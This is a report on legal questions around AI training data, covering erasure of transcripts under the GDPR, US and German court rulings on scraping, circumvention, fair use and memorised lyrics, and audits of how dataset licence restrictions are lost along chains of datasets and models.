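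A transcript is therefore covered if it is linked to the speaker's account or if its words identify the speaker. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published draft guidance on voice assistants. According to CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*, the guidance accepted anonymisation as a way of deleting voice data but recommended checking that the voice could no longer be identified. Transcription removes the voice but leaves details such as the name of the user's doctor or the address they asked for directions to.

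A face embedding is made to recognise someone, even though humans cannot read it. It is personal data for any company that can match it to a person, and the GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data apply when a company uses it to identify people.

Trained models are the hardest case. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The EDPB also accepted that a regulator could order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model. This is close to what was ordered in Everalbum, but a person who asks for erasure has no automatic right to that remedy.

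Once a company removes the identifiers from a record, a person may have no way to prove that the record is about them. The company can reply that it cannot tell whose data it holds, and the GDPR then largely suspends the right to erasure unless the person supplies information that identifies the record. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes may be personal data for a company that can reverse the codes, but not for one that can't. A transcript could therefore fall outside the right to erasure when it passes to another company, even though its text has not changed.

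Regulators have found that companies often anonymise data incorrectly. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) draws on answers that 32 authorities gathered from 764 organisations during 2025. Many organisations anonymised data instead of deleting it, and some only masked part of a record or replaced the name with a code, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements. Half of the authorities that responded about backups raised concerns about personal data left in them.

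This review is better evidence of how widespread deletion problems are than a complaint against one company would be. But the organisations described their own practices, and the sample is not representative because each authority decided whom to ask. The main findings concern deletion in general, not transcripts or trained models. The EDPB is preparing new guidelines on anonymisation that take the *SRB* ruling into account.

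### Meeting transcripts

The same problem could arise with AI tools that transcribe meetings, whose providers may hold a recording, a transcript and a summary. After the Alexa case, the FTC advised businesses that voice recordings and their transcripts both raise significant privacy concerns. It told companies covered by the children's privacy rule to delete copies in backups and separate databases too.

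The publicly known disputes over meeting tools are mainly private lawsuits. WNBF's *AI Meeting Notes Can Show Up As Evidence In Lawsuits* reported in July 2026 that people were suing over tools such as Microsoft Teams and Otter.ai. These suits concern recording without consent, so they may not settle whether a provider that deletes the audio must also delete the transcript and summary. A transcript also contains several people's words, and one participant may want it erased while another needs it as a record of what they agreed.

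## Court rulings on copying, converting and training

Lawsuits over AI training data raise three separate questions: whether the company got the material unlawfully, whether the converted copy would infringe copyright, and if so, whether the law excuses the copying because the company used it for training. A company can win on one question and lose on another. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US judge allowed Anthropic to train on books and to scan the ones it had bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones.

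Most of the rulings are early-stage decisions by US trial courts. The closest case to modality laundering is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which an appeals court ruled against a company that trained on text rewritten from protected text. Whether a company may transcribe videos for training is unsettled.

### Ignoring robots.txt

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumvention is a separate offence from copying the work, so a company might break section 1201 even if it then used the material lawfully.

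The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, brought a claim against OpenAI under the section. It had used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay off its sites, and alleged that the crawler scraped them anyway. Judge Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025 (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*) for two reasons. First, a robots.txt file does not control access, because a crawler can load the page by ignoring the request. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Second, ignoring a request is not circumvention, which requires something like decrypting a file or hacking into a computer.

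Ziff Davis then proposed an amended complaint with the more damaging allegations that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use robots.txt, found that obeying the files hindered its work, and reconfigured its crawler to bypass them. Stein rejected this version three days after rejecting the first, according to the lawyer Barry Sookman. Stein reasoned that the files still worked only if the crawler's builder chose to obey them, even if every reputable company does. On this reasoning, it doesn't matter whether a company ignores robots.txt by accident or on purpose.

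Both rulings came before any evidence, when the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Ziff Davis therefore lost on the law, and better proof would not have helped. But other trial judges don't have to follow Stein, and he left room for a different result on different facts. In a 2007 case, the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had enforced robots.txt itself, so users could not open the archived pages. Robots.txt might count as an access control when software enforces it.

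### Getting past YouTube's cipher

YouTube scrambles the address of each video's file with what plaintiffs call a "rolling cipher", and its player unscrambles the address when someone presses play. Record companies and video creators allege that AI developers downloaded files in bulk using software that defeats the cipher.

The main dispute is whether the cipher controls access or only copying. *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that the law bans selling tools that defeat either kind of control, but bans using them only against access controls. The AI companies say that because anyone can watch a public YouTube video, the cipher only stops people from keeping a copy. In a long-running case against the download site Yout, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) answers that the right to watch a stream doesn't include the right to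 download the file, according to *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube’s Alleged Copyright Barriers* (Van der Sar, 2025).

Both sides have a reasonable argument. Under the statute, a measure controls access if people ordinarily need to apply "information, or a process or a treatment" to reach the work, and YouTube's player does have to unscramble the address. But it does this for every visitor without asking for a password or payment, which is unusual for an access control.

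So far, judges have mostly let these claims go ahead. In April 2026, Judge Hellerstein refused to dismiss record companies' claim against the music generator Udio (*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). In August, Judge Saylor let other record companies add the claim to their suit against Suno, another music generator. Suno had argued that the addition was futile because the cipher controls only copying, according to *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026).

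Four more rulings, between August and November 2026, concern YouTube creators and developers of video models. Ted Entertainment, the company behind the channel h3h3 Productions, is a plaintiff in three of the suits.

- **Snap.** In August Judge Birotte ruled that Snap must face claims that it scraped YouTube to train models that make videos from text or images, as reported in MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
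- **ByteDance.** TikTok's owner argued in its motion that the creators had no standing to sue, which requires a real injury. In October a judge found that they had plausibly alleged both harm and the circumvention of at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
- **Apple.** Apple argued that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. Judge Seeborg let the suit proceed a week after the ByteDance ruling.
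- **Runway.** In November a New York judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action against the video company Runway, finding the allegations sufficient at this point, as reported in Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

These wins are weaker than OpenAI's win over Ziff Davis. The judges decided only that the creators' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. The creators still have to prove how the cipher works and that each company bypassed it. An appeals court could also end the whole line of cases. Hellerstein invited the parties to tell him when the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, decided the same question in the Yout case, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio’s motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention claim* (2026).

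Trial judges also disagree about related technology. SerpApi sells data that it scrapes from Google's search results. Masnick reported in Techdirt's *dmca 1201* posts that a California judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against SerpApi in July 2026, with permission to refile. In Reddit's separate suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company, another judge treated Google's bot-detection system as an access control even though people can read the results freely. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented the system, because it set the parameters and ran the queries.

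### What this means for transcripts

None of the four video suits is about turning speech into text. But a company violates section 1201 as soon as it gets past the barrier, so it should not matter whether it then trains a video model on the file or transcribes it. If the New York Times was right that OpenAI transcribed over a million hours of YouTube video, how OpenAI obtained the audio could decide a section 1201 case. Ted Entertainment has also sued OpenAI, and in an August brief, *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), it accuses the company of circumventing YouTube's access restrictions.

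Creators whose captions ended up in a dataset are in a worse position, because the cipher scrambles only the addresses of video and audio files. The script behind YouTube Subtitles requested captions just as a browser does. The creators would have to identify some other barrier that protected the text.

Section 1201, like YouTube's terms of service, may not apply to companies that later trained on the dataset. A company that downloads the Pile from a third party has not bypassed any protections on YouTube, whereas Perplexity allegedly ran the queries itself.

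### The Millette suits

David Millette, a YouTube creator, sued OpenAI in August 2024 in a proposed class action over the transcripts, and brought similar suits against Google and Nvidia. These first suits over transcription did not use section 1201. His original complaint against OpenAI relied on unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had profited unfairly at creators' expense, and on California's unfair competition law. It did not allege copyright infringement.

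Millette probably chose state law because an American creator generally has to register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few people register every video they upload. But federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect essentially the same rights. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim for this reason. Ziff Davis had argued that it objected to the use of its articles, not their reproduction, but Stein thought this was in substance a copyright claim. He cited two earlier decisions that had dismissed similar claims over AI training, both from the Northern District of California, the federal court where Millette sued.

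Millette's suits against Google and Nvidia ended in voluntary dismissals by September 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024). The suit against OpenAI was still pending at the end of August 2026. Because the dismissals were voluntary, they settled no legal question, including whether transcription is lawful. The creators' turn to section 1201 in 2026 makes sense, since courts have generally allowed this federal claim without copyright registration.

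### Does a transcript carry the copyright of the speech?

US copyright gives an owner several exclusive rights, including the right to reproduce a work in any medium and the right to make derivative works, such as translations, abridgments and film adaptations of novels.

The argument that a transcript is subject to the copyright in the spoken work is strong. A transcript of a scripted lecture reproduces the script. Copyright also covers most improvised talks once someone records them with the speaker's permission, because the recording fixes the words. A court might call the transcript a reproduction or, as with film subtitles, a derivative work, but both need permission unless an exception applies.

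However, some rights do not extend to a transcript, because copyright in a sound recording covers only the actual sounds. A record label that owns a recording of a song, but not the song itself, has no claim over a written copy of the lyrics, although the songwriter or music publisher does. A YouTuber who reads out a Victorian novel has no copyright in the words, and one who interviews a guest may not own what the guest says.

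The usual defence, that copyright doesn't protect facts or ideas, is a good one for someone who watches a lecture on photosynthesis and explains the subject in their own words, but a poor one for a verbatim transcript, which contains every sentence the lecturer chose. A developer could argue that it wants only the facts and the patterns of language, and that the transcript is just a means of getting them. That is a reason to excuse the copying, but the developer has still made a copy.

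Summaries are a harder case. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss novelists' claims over summaries that ChatGPT had written of their books, including George R.R. Martin's fantasy series. The summaries left out some plot twists, but he saw them as attempts to condense central elements that copyright protects, such as the setting, according to MLex's *OpenAI must face US copyright claims over ChatGPT, judge rules* (2025). This was also an early ruling, and it probably matters that the books were fiction, since Martin made up his plots and a chemistry lecturer does not make up the chemistry. A one-page summary of a film is therefore riskier for a developer than a one-page summary of a lecture.

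Conversion can also lead to a claim under section 1202 of the DMCA, which restricts removing copyright information, such as the author's name, when the person doing so knows or should know that this will help someone infringe. A plain transcript often omits the title and author. Stein let Ziff Davis pursue such claims over articles that OpenAI allegedly stripped of this information. In September 2026, however, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected an attempt to turn section 1202 into a broad source of liability, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). Mullin works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that welcomed the decision.

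### Scanning bought books

If a converted copy would otherwise infringe, a US court decides whether fair use excuses it by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of the original was used, and the effect on the market for the original. A use that does something new with the work, which courts call transformative, is more likely to qualify as fair use than one that replaces the original.

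*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the most useful ruling on conversion because Judge William Alsup assessed the change of format separately from the training. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages into searchable files and thrown the paper away. Alsup held that this was fair use because each file replaced a book Anthropic owned, there were no extra copies, and the company did not share the files. He also held that training a language model on books was highly transformative and a fair use.

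But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them as a general library. Alsup ruled that this was not fair use. The company settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed either part of the decision.

The reasoning about scanning does little to help a company that transcribes YouTube videos. A person who streams a video doesn't own a copy, so the transcript is a new copy, whereas Anthropic's scans replaced printed books it owned. The reasoning about training would help, since it doesn't depend on whether the words were first printed or spoken. But the pirated library cost Anthropic $1.5 billion even though its training was lawful, so a developer has good reason to worry about how it obtained a video.

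Alsup's view of training isn't settled law either. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, another California judge ruled for Meta but thought training without permission would usually not be fair use. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" on the authors' side.

### Memos written from headnotes

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is about Ross, a small company that wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judgment, each linked to the passage it comes from. The judgments are free for anyone to use, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

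Ross was building a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from judgments, and it needed training examples. Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, according to the company's argument as summarised in Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). Ross instead bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

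LegalEase's lawyers used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The District of Delaware noted in its 2025 opinion that their guide told them not to simply copy and paste. The passages graded "great" were usually those Westlaw had linked to the headnote. So the memos contained some of the Westlaw editors' judgement about which passages mattered, as well as traces of their wording.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared headnotes with the matching questions. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes whose questions closely resembled them but differed from the judgments. Bibas found that for 2,243 of these, no reasonable juror could deny that LegalEase had copied the headnote. He also rejected the fair use defense, partly because of the possible harm to a market for data to train legal AI, according to Dunning and Bepko (2026) in *The Open Questions in US Generative AI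 Copyright Litigation*.

The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, agreed on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose in order to compete directly with Westlaw. This was the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling covers only part of the case, which also includes a claim that Ross interfered with Thomson Reuters' contracts.

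The ruling counts against the idea that rewriting a text removes its copyright. Ross lost even though it never trained on the headnotes themselves and its product showed users only passages from judgments, which are in the public domain. Hiring a contractor to convert the headnotes did not help Ross either.

But the Third Circuit did not decide how far a rewrite must depart from the original to be safe, because Ross no longer disputed on appeal that LegalEase had copied the headnotes or that Ross was responsible for what LegalEase did. The best guide is Bibas's comparison. He found copying only where a question was close to the headnote and far from the judgment, and he left out nearly 600 of the expert's 2,830 headnotes. A more thorough rewrite, which a language model could now produce in seconds, might have passed his test.

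Critics think both courts went too far. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got the merger doctrine wrong, which says that copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. A headnote is supposed to state a rule of law briefly and accurately, usually in the court's own language, so there may not be many good ways to write one. If copyright protects short factual sentences like these, the freedom to reuse facts is narrower than it sounds.

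The legal scholar Matthew Sag objected to Bibas's opinion on different grounds in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). Courts had allowed companies to copy whole works as an intermediate step, for example to detect plagiarism or make books searchable, when the public did not receive the protected text. Sag found little explanation in the opinion of why Ross was different, apart from the similarity between its search tool and Westlaw's. The strongest answer to him is that Ross wanted lawyers to cancel their Westlaw subscriptions, whereas a plagiarism detector doesn't compete with the student essays it copies.

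That answer also limits the ruling's reach, because a general chatbot trained on lecture transcripts competes with the lectures much less directly than Ross competed with Westlaw. The court also stressed that Ross's system wasn't generative. Kevin Madigan nevertheless expects the reasoning to carry over to generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Courts in New York and California, where most of the large AI cases are, may consider the ruling but don't have to follow it.

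### Lyrics in a model's weights

A German court went further and treated a trained model as another form of the text. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the whole training set.

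In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It reasoned that the model output the lyrics too fully for chance to explain it, so they must be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The court held that this was reproduction, even though nobody can point to where a line is stored. An MP3 file, which also consists of numbers, is likewise considered a copy of a song.

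The court also considered the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them. It accepted that the exception can cover copies needed to assemble a training set, including conversion to another digital format. But in its view the exception does not cover a model that keeps the work. On this approach, transcribing a video might be lawful in Germany while training a model that can reproduce the transcript is not. Because the test is whether the words can be extracted from the model, a developer that prevents memorisation would have a much better defence.

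The judgment was open to appeal, and other European courts may disagree with it. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the photographs. The two courts applied different laws to different models, but they also differed on what it means to store a work. GEMA has also sued Suno in Munich over generated songs that it says closely resemble its members' music.

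### Treating later models as tainted

In all of these cases, the model is only a step or two from the original work. For longer chains, such as a novelist's book passing through three models, Mukherjee and Chang propose a presumption that any model derived principally from an infringing model's outputs is also tainted. They base this on the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule in US criminal law, which keeps evidence out of a trial if the police found it through an illegal search.

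The best argument for the proposal is that developers have evidence that copyright owners lack. Thomson Reuters could prove its case because it could compare LegalEase's questions with its own headnotes. After three generations of models, there would be nothing to compare. The FTC's settlement with Everalbum is a partial precedent, since it required the company to delete models developed even partly from users' photos. But that was a consumer protection case, and Everalbum had agreed to the terms.

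The proposal fits badly with copyright law. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence, even when it is reliable, mainly to deter police misconduct. Copyright is narrower, because an owner has to show that the defendant took protected expression. Bibas applied that test to each headnote, and a presumption about a whole model would largely skip it. If the third model in a chain learned only grammar and facts from the second, it may contain nothing that the novelist owns.

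The presumption would also rarely apply today. It requires a court to find that the first model's training infringed, but the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both ruled that the training at issue was fair use. Anthropic's violation was keeping pirated books. That would taint Claude, and every model trained on Claude's answers, only if unlawfully obtaining the data counts as part of the training.

Deciding which models are "principally derived" from another is also a problem. Much of the web is now model-written text, so a developer can train on a rival's outputs without knowing it. Large companies could probably reconstruct where most of their data came from, but a university group that downloaded a public dataset might not be able to. It would then lose for lack of records, even if it had copied nothing.

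Courts are therefore unlikely to adopt the full proposal unless legislators tell them to. A weaker version seems more workable. It would require a developer to disclose its sources once the owner shows good reason to suspect that a model descends from an infringing one. Judges can already order much of this disclosure during a lawsuit. But the novelist would still need some evidence to obtain it, and a model three generations removed from her book may not provide any.

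## Audits of licences along chains of datasets

Court cases deal with a few datasets at a time. To find out how often datasets lose their sources' restrictions overall, researchers have traced thousands of public datasets back to the websites and models that supplied their content. In the broadest of these audits, most of the text and speech was licensed for commercial use even though at least one of its sources restricted its use.

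### Licences and source terms

Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, examined 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024, of which 3,717 were text, 95 speech and 104 video. For each dataset, they recorded the licence its creators chose and the terms of its sources, such as YouTube's terms of service for a set of YouTube clips or OpenAI's terms of use for a set of ChatGPT answers.

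A dataset's licence can conflict with the terms of its sources because people can license only the rights they hold. Suppose a researcher scrapes videos from YouTube and publishes them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The researcher can't give away the rights of the people who made the videos, or release anyone from YouTube's terms.

People often repackage datasets and republish them without the original documentation. The annotators, who were AI researchers working with the relevant kind of data, therefore had to trace each dataset back through code repositories, websites and papers. They counted a source as restricted if its terms banned commercial use, crawling, AI development or use in general. A model counted as a restricted source if its provider banned using its outputs commercially or to train competing models. The annotators labelled a whole dataset restricted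 if at least one of its sources was restricted.

### How much content has a restricted source

Non-commercial licences cover 25 percent of the text datasets, 33 percent of the speech datasets and 32 percent of the video datasets. Source restrictions cover 99.8 percent of the text, 78 percent of the speech and 99 percent of the video. These shares are measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for text and in hours for speech and video. The paper's appendix also gives shares by number of datasets, which differ considerably.

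| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25.3% | 32.6% | 31.7% |
| Datasets with a restricted source | 87.5% | 23.2% | 70.2% |
| Content with a restricted source | 99.8% | 78.6% | 99.1% |
| Content with a commercial licence but a restricted source | 73.0% | 54.2% | 21.5% |
| Content with no clear licence and a restricted source | 5.7% | 0.5% | 43.9% |

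The paper reports that source restrictions cover "over 80%" of the content in each modality. This seems to be loose rounding, since text and video are close to 100 percent and speech is slightly below 80.

Only about 22 of the 95 speech datasets have a restricted source, but they contain more than three quarters of the hours. A developer can therefore easily find a small speech dataset without a known restriction, but can hardly avoid the restricted ones when collecting as much speech as possible.

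The best measure of lost restrictions is the share of content that has a licence allowing commercial use despite a restricted source. This share is highest for text, at 73 percent. Less than 0.1 percent of the text could be used commercially under both its licence and its source terms. The share is much lower for video, largely because so much video has no clear licence. The lack of a clear licence at least doesn't give developers false assurance.

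These figures probably overstate the problem. A text dataset with a million human answers and a hundred from GPT-4 counts as entirely restricted. Longpre and colleagues also call the restrictions "non-commercial", but the category includes bans on crawling, which a university can break without any commercial purpose.

A recorded restriction also doesn't mean that anyone broke a rule, since the dataset's creators may have had permission or the law may have allowed the use anyway. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether the terms are enforceable, but argue that they deserve attention as a sign of what the creators of the original data want. This argument is less convincing for YouTube, which bans outside crawling even when a video's uploader has chosen a permissive licence.

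The audit covers only public datasets, so the private collections of AI companies could be better or worse. Its text datasets are for post-training, the stage in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. It therefore provides little evidence about the much larger collections used for pretraining, such as the Pile. The speech datasets pair recordings with transcripts, but the audit doesn't trace whether those transcripts were reused in text datasets. It shows that restrictions often go missing, but not how often a change of modality was the reason.

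### YouTube and synthetic text

YouTube supplied 71 percent of the video and 69 percent of the speech in the audit. Speech researchers used to rely on phone calls, audiobooks and recordings of recruited speakers, but internet video has been their main source since 2018. The high figures for restricted speech and video therefore depend heavily on YouTube's terms, and would fall sharply if it allowed crawling.

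Newer datasets rely on YouTube even more. LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets, has released one based on 13.5 million hours of video, about twelve times the amount of video in the audit. YouTube supplied 97.1 percent of the videos. LAION publishes links to the videos instead of the files, along with AI-written captions for 55 million clips and 300 million still frames. If a creator deletes a video, its link stops working but the captions remain.

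LAION allows only non-commercial research and encourages users to respect copyright and the platforms' terms. LAION itself had downloaded about 80 million videos, mostly from a platform that bans scraping. This may have been lawful, because EU copyright law has an exception for data mining by research organisations.

Among sources of text, synthetic data grew fastest. In 2020 the audited datasets contained less than a thousandth as much synthetic text as text from encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia. By 2024 they contained a tenth as much, and models had become the fifth-largest source of text. OpenAI's models were the most popular. Unspecified versions of ChatGPT were used for 15 percent of the synthetic datasets and GPT-4 for 14 percent. As a result, the restriction on a text dataset often comes from an AI company that doesn't want competitors to train on its model's answers.

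### From a cookery video to a language model

Suppose a researcher downloads ten thousand cookery videos from YouTube and uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to describe what happens in each. The researcher publishes the descriptions under the permissive MIT licence. A company then trains a language model on them and releases it under Apache 2.0, which is also permissive.

YouTube's terms ban the download, so the researcher probably broke them at the start. OpenAI's terms apply once GPT-4V writes the descriptions. The cooks' copyright covers their footage and any scripted speech, but a newly worded description of someone chopping onions probably copies nothing that copyright protects.

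The restrictions stop being passed on when the researcher publishes the descriptions. The company never agreed to YouTube's or OpenAI's terms and sees only the MIT licence. Someone who downloads the finished model sees only the Apache licence, and may not know that its training data began as video. Longpre's annotators would have classed the descriptions as commercially licensed text with a restricted source.

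The researcher could have avoided this by copying the restrictions into the dataset's licence. *Vript* (2024), a real dataset of GPT-4V captions for YouTube and TikTok videos, does this. Its licence allows only academic use and requires users to comply with OpenAI's terms and the video platforms' copyright rules.

The Pile's creators documented the problem but didn't pass on a restriction. *The Pile* (2021) lists whether each component was public, whether its collection complied with the host's terms, and whether the authors had consented. YouTube Subtitles met only the first condition. The Pile's creators thought including it did little extra harm, partly because of "the difficulty of identifying particular files in the Pile". But that difficulty also made it harder for people to discover that their words were in the dataset. The disclosure was unusually candid, though a developer who looked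 only for a licence would have missed it.

### What common licences require after conversion

Creative Commons, a nonprofit, writes standard licences that anyone can attach to their work. All of them require attribution. Some also forbid commercial use or sharing adaptations, and some have a share-alike clause, which requires people who share an adaptation to use the same licence.

The current licences, version 4.0, define an adaptation as a modified work that needs the copyright holder's permission, such as a translation. They also let people make the technical changes needed to use a work in another medium or format, and those changes alone never create an adaptation.

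A transcript of a share-alike lecture could be either a change of format or an adaptation. If it is only a change of format, it is legally still the original lecture and stays under the original licence. If it is an adaptation, the share-alike clause requires the same licence. In either case, nobody should republish it under the MIT licence, and a ban on commercial use would still apply. But the licence doesn't restrict a summary that takes only the lecture's ideas.

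How licence conditions apply to training a model is less clear. According to Creative Commons, developers who share a model based on share-alike content would need to use the same licence to comply. However, the conditions matter only where copyright law requires permission. Creative Commons (2025) says that copyright often permits AI training, and advises creators that a stricter licence is not an effective way to prevent it. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief Jan 2026* (2026) notes that US courts decide case by case whether training is permitted, while the EU allows commercial data mining of lawfully accessed works unless the rights holder has opted out.

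The licence is more likely to bind a person who publishes a dataset of transcripts than a company that trains on it. Publishing gives the public the whole text, and a ruling that training is fair use wouldn't automatically excuse that.

Permissive licences also have conditions, mainly that people who redistribute the work include the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5 percent of the permissively labelled datasets it checked lacked the full licence text. Among models trained on datasets that had both the text and a notice, only 28 percent kept the notice. Omitting these is less serious than losing a non-commercial clause, because someone who labels a dataset "MIT" presumably wants others to reuse it, but a missing notice removes a clue to where the data came from.

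### Can AI companies restrict their models' outputs?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley doubt that US courts would enforce terms that forbid training competing models on a model's outputs.

They first argue that AI companies may have nothing to license in their models' outputs. A copyright licence has force because copying without permission would be infringement, but copyright largely doesn't protect what a model writes. Several companies also disclaim ownership of the outputs or assign any rights to the user.

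An AI company could sue for breach of contract instead. But Henderson and Lemley think that federal copyright law may override a contract restricting the reuse of uncopyrightable text, as it overrode Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim. Courts in different parts of the US disagree on the rule. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses such as disinformation. When they wrote, AI companies had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or an injunction.

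They also argue that many of these terms should be unenforceable because they discourage research and limit competition. The companies trained their models on content they scraped from other people, so it is hard to sympathise when they object to others doing the same.

The argument is weaker against a customer who accepted the terms and then collected a million answers to train a rival. Some courts distinguish such a promise from a copyright claim and would enforce it. Someone who hadn't accepted the terms could still face a claim for encouraging a customer to break them, much as Thomson Reuters accuses Ross of interfering with its contracts. The lack of lawsuits is also ambiguous, since it may reflect the difficulty of proving that a rival trained on an AI company's outputs.

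Terms can also influence behaviour without a lawsuit, because an AI company can close accounts and cautious developers may avoid the data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an earlier audit of text datasets, notes that risk-averse developers already avoid valuable datasets when they can't tell whether a licence applies. Henderson and Lemley accept that unenforceable terms leave AI companies with fewer ways to stop harmful uses, but would prefer legislators to ban those uses directly.

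Third parties can probably freely use much of the synthetic text that the audits class as restricted, though the law is unsettled. For simplicity, the 2023 audit counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence, while acknowledging that they might not bind people who hadn't generated the data themselves. The later audit's figure of 99.8 percent for text depends partly on the same choice. Losing track of the source matters more for speech and video, because the people who made the recordings usually hold copyright in them.

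### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Later audits have used software to trace more datasets than people could by hand. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) at LG AI Research built a program that finds a dataset's sources, then the sources of those sources, and so on. The program scores each dataset in the chain from 1 (riskiest) to 5 on criteria such as the right to modify the data. For each criterion, the original dataset gets the lowest score anywhere in its chain, and a weighted sum of these scores determines its overall risk.

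Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use, only 605, or 21 percent, still had an acceptable level of risk after tracing. UltraFeedback, a text dataset with an MIT licence, was one that failed. It looked low-risk by itself, but the program found GPT-4 and Common Crawl among its sources.

Taking the lowest score makes almost any long chain look risky, because so much text ultimately comes from web crawls. The ratings are also LG's own assessment of legal risk, and a court might disagree. Still, the program missed fewer than 19 percent of the important sources, while human experts missed more than 35 percent. Manual audits may therefore overlook some restrictions as well as exaggerate others.

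Licence restrictions can be lost even when data is not converted to another modality. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined copied files in a large dataset of computer code. For more than 60 percent of them, the dataset and a separate archive of code history listed different projects as the origin. Hundreds of thousands of files came from projects with restrictive licences.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licences along 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and then to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. Permissive licences survived to the application in 95.1 percent of the chains that began with one. Share-alike licences survived in only 739 of 15,678 chains, or 4.7 percent. The licence of the dataset Wukong100m bans commercial use and adaptations, but none of the 89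 models trained on it kept those restrictions.

About 62 percent of the chains included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. The Pile was one of these datasets, and models trained on it reached 2,139 applications.

The low survival rates don't necessarily mean that developers broke the licences. If a model isn't legally an adaptation of its training data, its developer may not have had to keep a share-alike licence. An application's licence usually covers only its own code, so a program that downloads a model hasn't changed the model's licence. The chains also overlap heavily, and one Wikipedia dataset starts 4,849 of them.

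The method can also miss restrictions that were lost before the chain began. It would count the cookery descriptions as a success because the dataset and the model both have permissive licences, even though the terms of YouTube and OpenAI had already been lost. Finding those terms would require tracing the dataset back to its sources, as Longpre and colleagues did, as well as forward to the applications.

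Outsiders can't start an audit of most models, because only 7.1 percent of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Jewitt and colleagues could not tell whether the developers who declare it follow licences more or less carefully than the rest.

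## Opt-out signals and disclosure rules as written

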